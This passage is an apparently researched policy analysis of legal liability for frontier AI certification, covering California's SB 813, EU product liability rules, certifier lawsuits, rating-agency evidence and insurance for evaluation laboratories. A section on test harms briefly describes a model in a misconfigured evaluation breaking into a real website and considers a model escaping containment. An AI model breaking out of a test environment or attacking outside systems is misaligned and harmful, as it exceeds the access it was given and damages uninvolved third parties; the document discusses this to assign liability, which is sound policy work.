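California considered most of these options while writing SB 813. The idea behind the bill came partly from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who later became a policy fellow at Fathom, the bill's sponsor. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argued that American injury lawsuits work badly. Most end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent, and awards for similar harms vary widely. By most estimates, only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

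Ball proposed a safe harbour, a rule that shields from liability anyone who meets set conditions. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers, and nobody could sue a certified developer over a customer's misuse of its model unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. His figures are a good argument for a cheaper way of paying victims, but a weaker one for a safe harbour, which pays them nothing.

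The first version of SB 813 was considerably more generous to companies than Ball's proposal, and later versions took most of this protection away.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Full defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care |
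| January 2026 | None stated |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" |

The March 2025 defence protected companies that used a certified model as well as the developer that built it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The state could have revoked the certifier's designation, but that would not have compensated the family.

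The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that covered only developers. A claimant could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption" (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This looks like the weak kind of presumption, so in a negligence suit like Ana's it would have added little to the ordinary rules. It could still have made trials longer if the parties argued over whether it applied. The committee estimated that staff for an eight-hour court day cost about $10,500.

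The bill stalled in 2025. In October of that year, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom was planning a new version with a different type of legal protection. The January 2026 version appears to have had no legal protection, since the Senate's floor analysis lists no clause on lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade association, then objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The sentence that became law was added in July, in amendments set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

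According to the text on GovBuddy, the enacted sentence makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with a standard identified under the act, whether or not the result is good. A claimant might therefore cite a critical audit, just as a developer might cite a favourable one. It is unclear which standards will qualify, because late amendments removed the commission that was to write them. Following such a standard does not decide a case, and under the act, failing to follow one does not by itself make anyone liable.

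Ana would therefore have to prove carelessness in California, and the court could consider the certificate along with the ignored complaints. Another California law, AB 316, would also help her. According to the California Legislature's summary, it prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they may still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or anyone could have foreseen it.

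### Whether certification should earn legal protection

The main argument for stronger protection is that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which discusses the version with the full defence, praises it for rewarding companies that act early and making their legal position more predictable. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become a "strategic asset". Academic and civil society supporters also wanted independent experts to write the standards, because AI changes too fast for ordinary legislation. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certified companies would still face some legal risk, but less than the rest of the industry.

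American law already gives the makers of some high-risk medical devices a nearly full defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a device blocks most state-law claims that its design or labelling was unsafe. The precedent offers limited support to SB 813's early versions because the FDA reviews these devices itself, spending about 1,200 hours on each application according to the Court, and manufacturers cannot choose a more lenient reviewer.

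A market of private certifiers is much easier to exploit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among competing certifiers. It also predicted that certified developers would do only what the certificate required and have little reason to look for new dangers afterwards. Companies using a certified model might avoid looking at all, because knowing of a danger could make the harm appear intentional.

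Ball's proposal partly addressed leniency. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid disreputable certifiers. This would work only if the government noticed the negligence. The March 2025 bill let the Attorney General revoke a designation after a certified model caused significant harm, but three advocacy groups complained that developers would keep their protection during the revocation process, and gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane.

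The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that developers did not need a special defence. Courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so a good certifier's standards would help a careful developer without any new law. Victims should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor. This seems right, and the enacted sentence means nearly the same thing.

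The bill drew opposition from the industry its liability shield would have protected. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it in April 2025, partly because it found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. Fathom had its own stake in the bill, since it told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers. Few commenters addressed liability shields in the consultation behind NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have them. Another commenter warned of "liability-washing", meaning that companies might commission audits to escape liability.

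Legislators who still want to reward certification could limit the protection to what the laboratory tested. Ana's developer might then get a presumption that it had adequately tested the agent's response to alarms before release, but no protection for later ignoring complaints. The developer should also have to prove that it gave the laboratory all the relevant evidence. Stronger protection seems premature while nobody knows how often AI evaluators are wrong.

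### European rules on standards and defective products

European Union law also gives compliance some legal weight, mainly in a company's dealings with regulators. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to show where the system or model falls short. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, their developers may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code does not create the presumption.

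A company gets the presumption by following the standard, so it can often benefit without hiring a laboratory. The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The wording of the standard is therefore very important, because a company could get the presumption with good paperwork alone if the standard required nothing more.

An injured person's claim comes under a different law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected this date, which was 9 December in the original text. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

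The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Ana would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the directive, the court must presume that the agent was defective if Ana shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this sort of damage. The court does not have to presume that the agent was safe if the developer shows that it met every requirement, because compliance is only one circumstance among many. A voluntary certificate presumably counts for no more. Compliance frees the developer from liability only if the defect resulted from obeying the law.

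Article 9 deals with evidence that only the developer holds. Once Ana has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the other customers' complaints and the full laboratory report. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, courts can restrict access to documents, limit who attends a hearing or allow only redacted material. The developer can also obtain evidence from Ana if it shows that it needs that evidence to answer her claim.

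If the developer does not disclose what it should, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if Ana shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. Switching off a boiler's safety alarm probably counts as such a malfunction. Once Ana has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. A burst boiler is typical of the damage a silenced alarm causes.

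Another presumption applies if the case is so complex that Ana would face excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, for example because nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. She then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This meaningfully lowers the standard of proof in countries such as Germany, where civil courts normally have to be fully convinced. According to the National Law Review, the directive's stated reason is that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure.

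The developer may rebut all these presumptions, and a report from a strict laboratory could help it do so. But the report would have to address what went wrong in Ana's house. An agent that handles 299 simulated alarms without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 1%, so that result would not prove that the agent responded properly to Ana's alarm.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so the defence fails if another laboratory could have found the defect, even if the certifier did not. The developer also cannot avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe when first sold if the developer's own software update introduced the defect, so a certificate for an earlier version would be of little use.

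The directive makes finding defects more valuable to developers than collecting certificates, which should favour strict laboratories. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, loss of non-professional data, or damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes. A company could not claim under it if an AI agent broke into its network. If a criminal misused a defective model to injure someone, the criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability to the victim.

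Claims outside the directive, including many claims that somebody used AI carelessly, depend largely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims, which would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the EU's lawmakers to agree on it, and it formally did so later that year. A claimant who has to prove fault may therefore get much more help in one EU country than in another.

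### Questioning the person behind the report

American criminal law has a safeguard that applies however much weight a laboratory report carries. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the analysts did not testify. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses against the defendant, so he had a Sixth Amendment right to confront them by questioning them in court.

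Massachusetts argued that the defence did not need to question analysts about neutral scientific tests. The majority answered that an analyst may be incompetent or under pressure to help the prosecution, and that questioning can expose both. The certificates in the case gave the result without the method, so the defence could not tell which tests the analysts had run. The dissenters thought that questioning would seldom reveal a mistake and would keep analysts away from their work. Their doubt about questioning had some basis, since Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the same state laboratory, testified in many drug cases before investigators discovered in 2012 that she had been faking results.

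*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) dealt with a way around this rule. The analyst who had tested the suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so the prosecution called a colleague who had taken no part in the testing. He read her notes and report and gave what the state called an independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and those statements support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them as evidence of their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the statements were of the formal kind the Sixth Amendment covers.

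These rulings would not help Ana directly, because the Sixth Amendment protects only defendants in criminal trials. But the reasoning applies equally to a developer that relies on a laboratory report against her. She would want to ask who chose the 299 simulated alarms, whether any of them resembled hers, and whether the laboratory left out any trials. Only somebody who did the work can answer all these questions, so a manager who has read the report is in much the same position as the substitute expert in *Smith*.

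Redactions make the problem worse for AI reports. Ana might see the laboratory's conclusion without the evidence, and a confidentiality agreement might discourage the evaluator from explaining it. A developer that wants a court to weigh a report should therefore have to make the evaluator who led the tests available for questioning, and its contract with the laboratory should expressly allow this. Ana's expert should be able to read the unredacted report under a court order that protects trade secrets. If the evidence includes instructions for making a weapon, a government expert with the right clearance could read that part and answer both sides' questions.

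If the developer refuses, the court should disregard every conclusion that depends on the hidden evidence but keep any findings supported by what Ana can see. She should still be able to rely on unfavourable findings and not lose them just because the developer has redacted the details.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for the public, in a framework that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version of a developer's risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. That opinion would help a court decide which redactions to examine first. Ana's side would still need to ask its own questions, because the evaluator would write before anyone knew about her boiler.

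When an AI model has graded the test results, nobody can usefully question it about its reasons. Ana's expert could instead rerun the model and check whether it gives the same grades and whether people agree with them. This works only if the laboratory has kept the exact version of the grader, its instructions and the transcripts it graded. The developer would also have to keep the version of the agent that the laboratory tested.

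Laboratories need to keep the records behind a certificate for as long as people can sue. SB 813 requires independent verification organizations to keep whatever they redact from their annual reports for five years, and AB 1405 requires auditors to keep an audit's supporting documents for ten. The European Union generally lets people sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. A laboratory that follows only the five-year rule could delete the evidence behind its certificate years before the last claim is filed.

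## Making the laboratory liable for wrong results

A laboratory's records can also show that the laboratory itself was careless. Suppose the laboratory that certified Ana's heating agent had tested an old version by mistake. Ana could sue the laboratory as well as the developer, and if the developer had gone bankrupt, the laboratory would be the only one left to sue. Whether she won against the laboratory would depend on how far the law makes those who vouch for something liable to people who didn't hire them.

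### Who can sue a certifier

The developer has the simplest claim because it has a contract with the laboratory. It can claim the sales it lost because the laboratory carelessly refused to certify its system, or the damages it had to pay customers because the laboratory carelessly passed it. Testing contracts commonly cap such claims, sometimes at little more than the fee. A developer that wanted an easy pass also has no reason to complain about a careless one until somebody is hurt.

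The cap does not bind Ana, who signed nothing, but she has to show that the laboratory owed her a duty of care. Courts have been reluctant to find such a duty when a stranger has lost only money. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and a finance company called Ultramares lost the money it had lent. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected Ultramares's negligence claim. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the ruling let outsiders sue for negligence only if they were in effect intended beneficiaries of the auditor's contract. Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He still allowed fraud claims against auditors, so this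 rule would not protect a laboratory that invented its results.

American states now differ on when an auditor is liable to outsiders who rely on an audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the strictest states hold the auditor liable only if it knew that a particular outsider intended to rely on the audit for a particular purpose, and did something that links it to that reliance. Other states also protect a limited group whom the auditor expected to receive the report.

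Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought a company whose audited accounts allegedly showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. Such a duty required foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship, and it had to be fair to impose it. The judges thought the law required audits to help shareholders supervise a company, not to help investors decide whether to buy it. A laboratory can therefore limit its liability by stating what its report is for and who may rely on it.

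A different rule applies to physical harm. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who provides a service to one person can be liable for physical harm to another if they should have recognised that the service was necessary for that other person's protection and they performed it carelessly. It must also be true that their carelessness increased the risk, that they had taken over a duty their client owed the victim, or that the client or the victim relied on them. Ana need not have seen the certificate, because it is enough that the developer relied on it when putting the agent on sale. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware used this section to let a claim proceed against Underwriters Laboratories after a fire extinguisher of a design the company had approved exploded and injured someone.

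English judges have protected certifiers more from claims for property damage than from claims for personal injury. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim against a ship classification society whose surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. The ship sank with cargo worth about $6 million. Three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured in a crash.

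The same division between physical injury and financial loss would probably apply to AI evaluators. Someone injured by a system that an evaluator carelessly passed has a plausible claim, at least in the United States, while a company that lost money when an AI agent broke into its network would find it much harder to win one.

### The PIP breast implants

Suing a certifier proved difficult after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold women around the world breast implants filled with industrial silicone. PIP's paperwork listed an approved medical silicone. In 1997 PIP had hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, a certifier that an EU government has designated to check products under EU law. TÜV had to review the implants' design and audit PIP's quality system.

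TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or have finished implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP soon became insolvent, so patients sought compensation from TÜV, the certifier.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the rules had required of TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or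 read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from one.

This rule gives a certifier a reason not to open the invoices, because they may contain evidence that would oblige it to investigate. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had ignored a warning sign. In 2020 the same court accepted that a notified body that broke the rules could in principle owe patients damages.

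French courts changed direction several times. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. In January 2017, in another case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women €3,000 each, a total of €60 million. France's highest civil court set aside the 2015 ruling in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. Courts in two neighbouring countries had reached opposite outcomes on the same audits under the same EU rules, and some patients had waited more than a decade.

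The EU changed the checks before the lawsuits were resolved. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires at least one every five years. During that audit the notified body must test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material the manufacturer made or bought match the quantities in the finished products. Schmitt had said that almost exactly this check would have exposed PIP.

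Naming the check also makes carelessness easier to prove, since a patient only has to show that the certifier skipped it. A similar rule for frontier models could require the laboratory to confirm, without warning the developer, that customers are getting the version it tested.

### Whether liability makes certifiers more accurate

The threat of lawsuits could make a certifier more careful, or it could lead the certifier to refuse more products without judging them any better. The most detailed evidence comes from credit rating agencies, which had given high grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, agencies could usually defend a rating as an opinion protected by free speech, unless a claimant showed that they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the act, a claimant could instead allege that the agency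 had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to punish agencies.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared ratings from before and after the act, using 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of non-financial American companies between January 2006 and May 2012 and adjusting for each company's finances. If the law had improved the agencies' work, ratings should have become more accurate. If it had mainly frightened the agencies, they should have given lower ratings and raised more false alarms, and investors should have taken their downgrades less seriously.

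The results suggest that the rating agencies acted out of fear. The odds of a "junk" grade, meaning one below investment grade, were 1.19 times as high after the act. The odds of a false warning, which the study defines as a junk grade for a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, an increase in probability of about 14 percentage points. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the act and 0.65% after it. The reaction to upgrades did not change significantly.

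The act applied to every agency at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared industries. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future business to protect in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.35 elsewhere. The effects were also stronger when the researchers moved their starting date closer to the act's passage. An economic recovery alone would not obviously produce either pattern.

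The study is weaker evidence that ratings became less accurate. A false warning is the equivalent of a laboratory's false fail. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the researchers had no false passes to count and could not tell whether the act prevented any. Most junk bonds survive the year, so almost any move towards lower grades creates more false warnings by the study's measure. The researchers got the same results with a two-year period and with a lower grade, but neither change removes this problem. They also found lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, although without the difference between industries.

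deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, disputes their conclusion. He looked at ratings from 2004 to 2013 and also tested how well agencies ranked companies by risk, how stable the ratings were, and how early they warned of defaults. Ratings were as good after the crisis as before it, or better. He agrees that lenders relied on them less, but blames the damage that the mortgage failures did to the agencies' reputation. Reliance on Fitch, which had played a smaller part in those failures, fell less. His explanation fits the evidence at least as well, but his later period begins a year before the act, so he cannot credit liability with the improvement either.

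Another disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2015) separated the crisis, when prices reacted most strongly to rating changes, from the calmer years before it. Dimitrov and colleagues had combined the two.

| Study | Issuers of the bonds | Period before the act | Price fall on a downgrade, before | Price fall on a downgrade, after |
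|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues | Non-financial companies | 2006 to July 2010, including the crisis | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues | Non-financial companies | Before the crisis | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues | Financial companies | Before the crisis | 0.45% | 0.24% |

With the calmer baseline, downgrades of ordinary companies were more informative to investors after the act, while downgrades of financial companies, which are harder to assess, were less informative. This is discouraging for AI evaluation, because AI systems are even harder to assess.

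Later work is more favourable to liability. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act*, found that after the act, ratings depended more on companies' financial figures and predicted defaults better. A working paper, *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022), found that agencies waited for more quarters of good results before upgrading a company, and that fewer upgrades were followed by a reversal or default. Downgrades hardly changed, which makes sense because investors sue over ratings that were too high.

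The rating agencies probably became more cautious and somewhat more careful. The caution had a drawback, since companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated ones, according to *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021).

Research on auditors also finds more caution, but less evidence of better work. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) found that auditors in states where outsiders could sue them more easily warned more often that a struggling company might not survive. When California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply restricted such suits, the warnings became less common there than elsewhere. The finding shows that auditors respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but not whether the extra warnings were right.

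A study by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues comes closer to measuring quality, by counting how often companies later had to correct their accounts. It used changes between 2000 and 2015 in a state rule that limits when auditors may blame a client's own negligence. According to the Translational Research Center's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (2025), corrections became rarer when states moved responsibility towards the companies, but did not change significantly when states moved it towards the auditors. Companies facing more liability also paid higher audit fees, which suggests that they bought more thorough audits.

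In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, Lennox and Li found no evidence that audits got worse after firms became limited liability partnerships, which shield partners' personal wealth. This doesn't prove that auditors' liability is useless, because the firms still had their own assets and reputations to lose.

### When the laboratory cannot pay

Liability deters a laboratory only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, because the victim cannot collect all the damages a court awards.

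Suppose a laboratory has $70 million in assets, and passing a model leniently would keep a client worth $10 million in profit, which the laboratory's owners can take out before anyone sues. If the model causes $5 billion of harm, the laboratory loses only $70 million. The threat of liability deters it only if the chance of having to pay exceeds 10/70, or about 14%. For a laboratory that could pay the full $5 billion, a chance above 0.2% would be enough.

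A 14% chance would be hard to reach. Even if one lenient pass in ten led to a disaster, and in half of those cases victims could trace it to the laboratory and win, the chance would be only 5%. The expected penalty would be $3.5 million, well below the $10 million profit.

The choice of liability rule can help a little. Under negligence, a laboratory pays for harm that follows from a wrong pass only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a better reason to take care, even though strict liability sounds tougher.

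For example, suppose careful testing costs an extra $3 million and lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%. Under strict liability, care cuts the laboratory's expected payments from $3.5 million to $1.4 million, a saving of $2.1 million, so the laboratory won't spend the $3 million. Under negligence, a careful laboratory pays nothing, so care saves $3.5 million, more than it costs. But if victims can prove carelessness in court only half the time, care saves only $1.75 million, and the laboratory again won't pay for it. Negligence therefore works best with detailed rules on what a test must include, like those the EU adopted after PIP.

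A damages cap set below the laboratory's assets reduces the incentive further. With a $20 million cap, the chance of paying would have to exceed 50% to deter the lenient pass. A cap above $70 million would not change the laboratory's incentives, but it might persuade an insurer to offer cover.

The ICAEW, which represents accountants, objects to a different feature of liability, that one party can be made to pay the others' shares. In its example, a court finds a dishonest employee 80% responsible for a fraud, a software company 10% and the auditors 10%. The employee has few assets and the software company has closed, so the auditors pay everything. The ICAEW adds that the largest firms cannot buy enough insurance. It has an obvious interest in limiting what auditors pay. Making each party pay only its own share would meet the objection, but the victim would then bear whatever the others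 could not pay.

Compulsory insurance can make a laboratory bear more of the losses it might cause. A laboratory with $70 million has little reason to buy $500 million of cover voluntarily, because 86% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. If the law requires the policy, and if careful testing lowers the chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.2%, a fair premium falls from $5 million to $1 million. The laboratory then saves $4 million in premiums by testing carefully, and victims can claim up to $500 million.

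Liability insurance gives a laboratory a reason to be careful only if the insurer can see how careful it is. Otherwise, insurance weakens the incentive, because a fully insured laboratory pays the same premium whatever it does. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion about insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insurer could check a laboratory's proficiency test results, staffing and records fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether evaluators had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. The EU already requires notified bodies to carry insurance suited to the risk of the devices they certify, unless their government accepts the liability.

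Requiring laboratories to hold a minimum amount of capital would also put more money at stake. But it would exclude small laboratories that could pay for the average harm they cause, though not the worst case, and there are already few laboratories that evaluate AI.

A laboratory that can lose its licence also risks its future earnings. If those are worth $100 million, it stands to lose $170 million in total, and the chance of a penalty needed to deter a lenient pass falls from 14% to about 6%. The regulator can also revoke the licence before anyone is hurt, so this seems the best of the remedies for rare disasters. If back-checks expose one lenient pass in five and the laboratory loses its licence each time, the expected loss from a lenient pass is $20 million, twice the profit.

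Regulators may hesitate to close a laboratory that nobody can replace, which weakens the threat of closure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its American audit practice in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing the investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the "big five" audit firms had become four. A regulator of AI laboratories should be able to suspend a laboratory's licence for one kind of test, so that it has an option between a warning and closure.

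### What heavy liability would do to AI evaluators

The sums above overstate what most AI evaluators could pay. Many are nonprofits or young companies, and the catastrophes they test for could cost billions of dollars. Damages could never compensate the victims, and increasing the award tenfold would make no difference to an organisation that the original award would already bankrupt.

A nonprofit that takes no fee does not earn $10 million from a lenient pass, so liability would give it little extra reason to be honest. But it would give the nonprofit a strong reason to avoid risky subjects, since defending against even a meritless lawsuit could use up a year's grants.

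Certifiers can withdraw quickly when they face liability, as rating agencies did. Another section of Dodd-Frank made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that companies included in the documents they file before selling securities. The agencies refused to let companies include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, according to Dimitrov and colleagues, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings for those products. If a law made an evaluator's approval compulsory and exposed evaluators to unlimited claims, they could halt releases by refusing to give approval. The government would then have to choose between relaxing the liability and keeping models off the market.

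Evaluators who stayed in the market might list every conceivable danger in their reports so that no victim could say they had missed one. This would make the reports uninformative. Courts could discourage it by judging whether the laboratory did the tests it described and reported them accurately, rather than whether something later went wrong.

AI evaluators who ask for legal protection often want protection for the act of testing rather than immunity for wrong results. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety testing. Developers' terms of use often forbid what such tests involve, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous material. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal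 hacking law, but that policy does not stop private companies from suing.

This protection should be easy to grant, because it takes nothing away from people like Ana. It is also sensible to protect evaluators who reported honestly from lawsuits over unfavourable findings, since a rich developer could otherwise silence a small laboratory with legal bills. But an evaluator that can be sued over false passes and not over false fails will lean towards failing models.

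Immunity for laboratories that carelessly pass a model is harder to defend. A reasonable compromise would base an evaluator's liability on what it promises. A research group that publishes findings and approves nothing could have broad protection. A laboratory whose certificate lets a developer release a model, or helps the developer in court, should be liable for negligence up to the amount of its compulsory insurance. It should lose this cap and any other protection if it invented results or hid a financial interest in the outcome.

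### When the test itself causes harm

Laboratories can also harm people who have nothing to do with the product. During one of Irregular's misconfigured exercises, for example, a model broke into a real website. The website's owner did not rely on any report, so the arguments about auditors and investors do not apply. The owner's claim is that the people running the test failed to contain it.

The laboratory is the obvious defendant if it built the test environment and controlled the model's internet access. The developer may share the blame if it supplied a model without safeguards and never asked how the laboratory would contain it. The owner, as an outsider, can hardly be expected to know who configured what, so the law should let the owner recover the full loss from either party and leave the two to divide it under their contract. A frontier developer can usually pay its share, unlike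 the dishonest employee in the ICAEW's example.

Strict liability suits this kind of harm better than it suits wrong certificates. The laboratory chooses when to run the test and can stop it, while the website's owner can do little to prevent the damage. Most such losses should also be small enough for a laboratory or its insurer to pay, so the judgment-proof problem is less serious. An insurer can inspect a test network before covering it, which is much easier than judging whether an evaluation was thorough.

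The protection for good-faith testing should not extend to these claims. Even the Justice Department's policy covers only research carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, and a laboratory that gives a hacking model an unmonitored internet connection would struggle to meet that condition. If a model escapes despite proper precautions, prosecutors should not charge the evaluators, but the laboratory should still pay for the damage.

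## Dividing the burden for frontier AI between developer, laboratory and state

Lawmakers regulating frontier AI have to settle access, payment, burden of proof and liability in a single scheme. As of late November 2026, most of the rules in force make outside testing optional for developers, and stricter rules either take effect later or are only proposals.

### The rules in force and California's proposal

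The table compares four schemes. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026, and the RAISE Act is a similar law in New York.

| | White House Accord | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary pledge | Law (RAISE from January 2027) | Law, with an optional code | Proposal |
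| Who must commission an outside assessment? | The six signatories, by their own promise | Nobody | Developers that signed the code, with exceptions | Large frontier developers |
| Who chooses the laboratory? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Left to the legislature, with state assignment as an option |
| Who must prove what? | Nobody has an enforceable duty | The developer must describe its safety practices, and the state must prove a violation | The developer must justify to the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable | The developer must meet state standards, and the state must show imminent danger before a shutdown |
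| What follows from an undecided result? | Nothing binding | Nothing automatic, so the model can stay on sale | The developer must allow for the uncertainty when it decides whether to proceed | Depends on standards that the state has yet to write |
| Who sees the unredacted findings? | Whoever the developer allows | Mainly the developer | The AI Office sees the developer's own report | State regulators |

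President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. No court can enforce these promises, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the White House's displeasure. The Accord also does little to make evaluators independent. OpenAI itself picked the four evaluators in its November agreements, which it counts towards its commitments.

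SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which CalMatters describes as the risk of a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The RAISE Act follows the same approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. California's two new laws on auditors regulate who may perform audits but don't require anyone to commission one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

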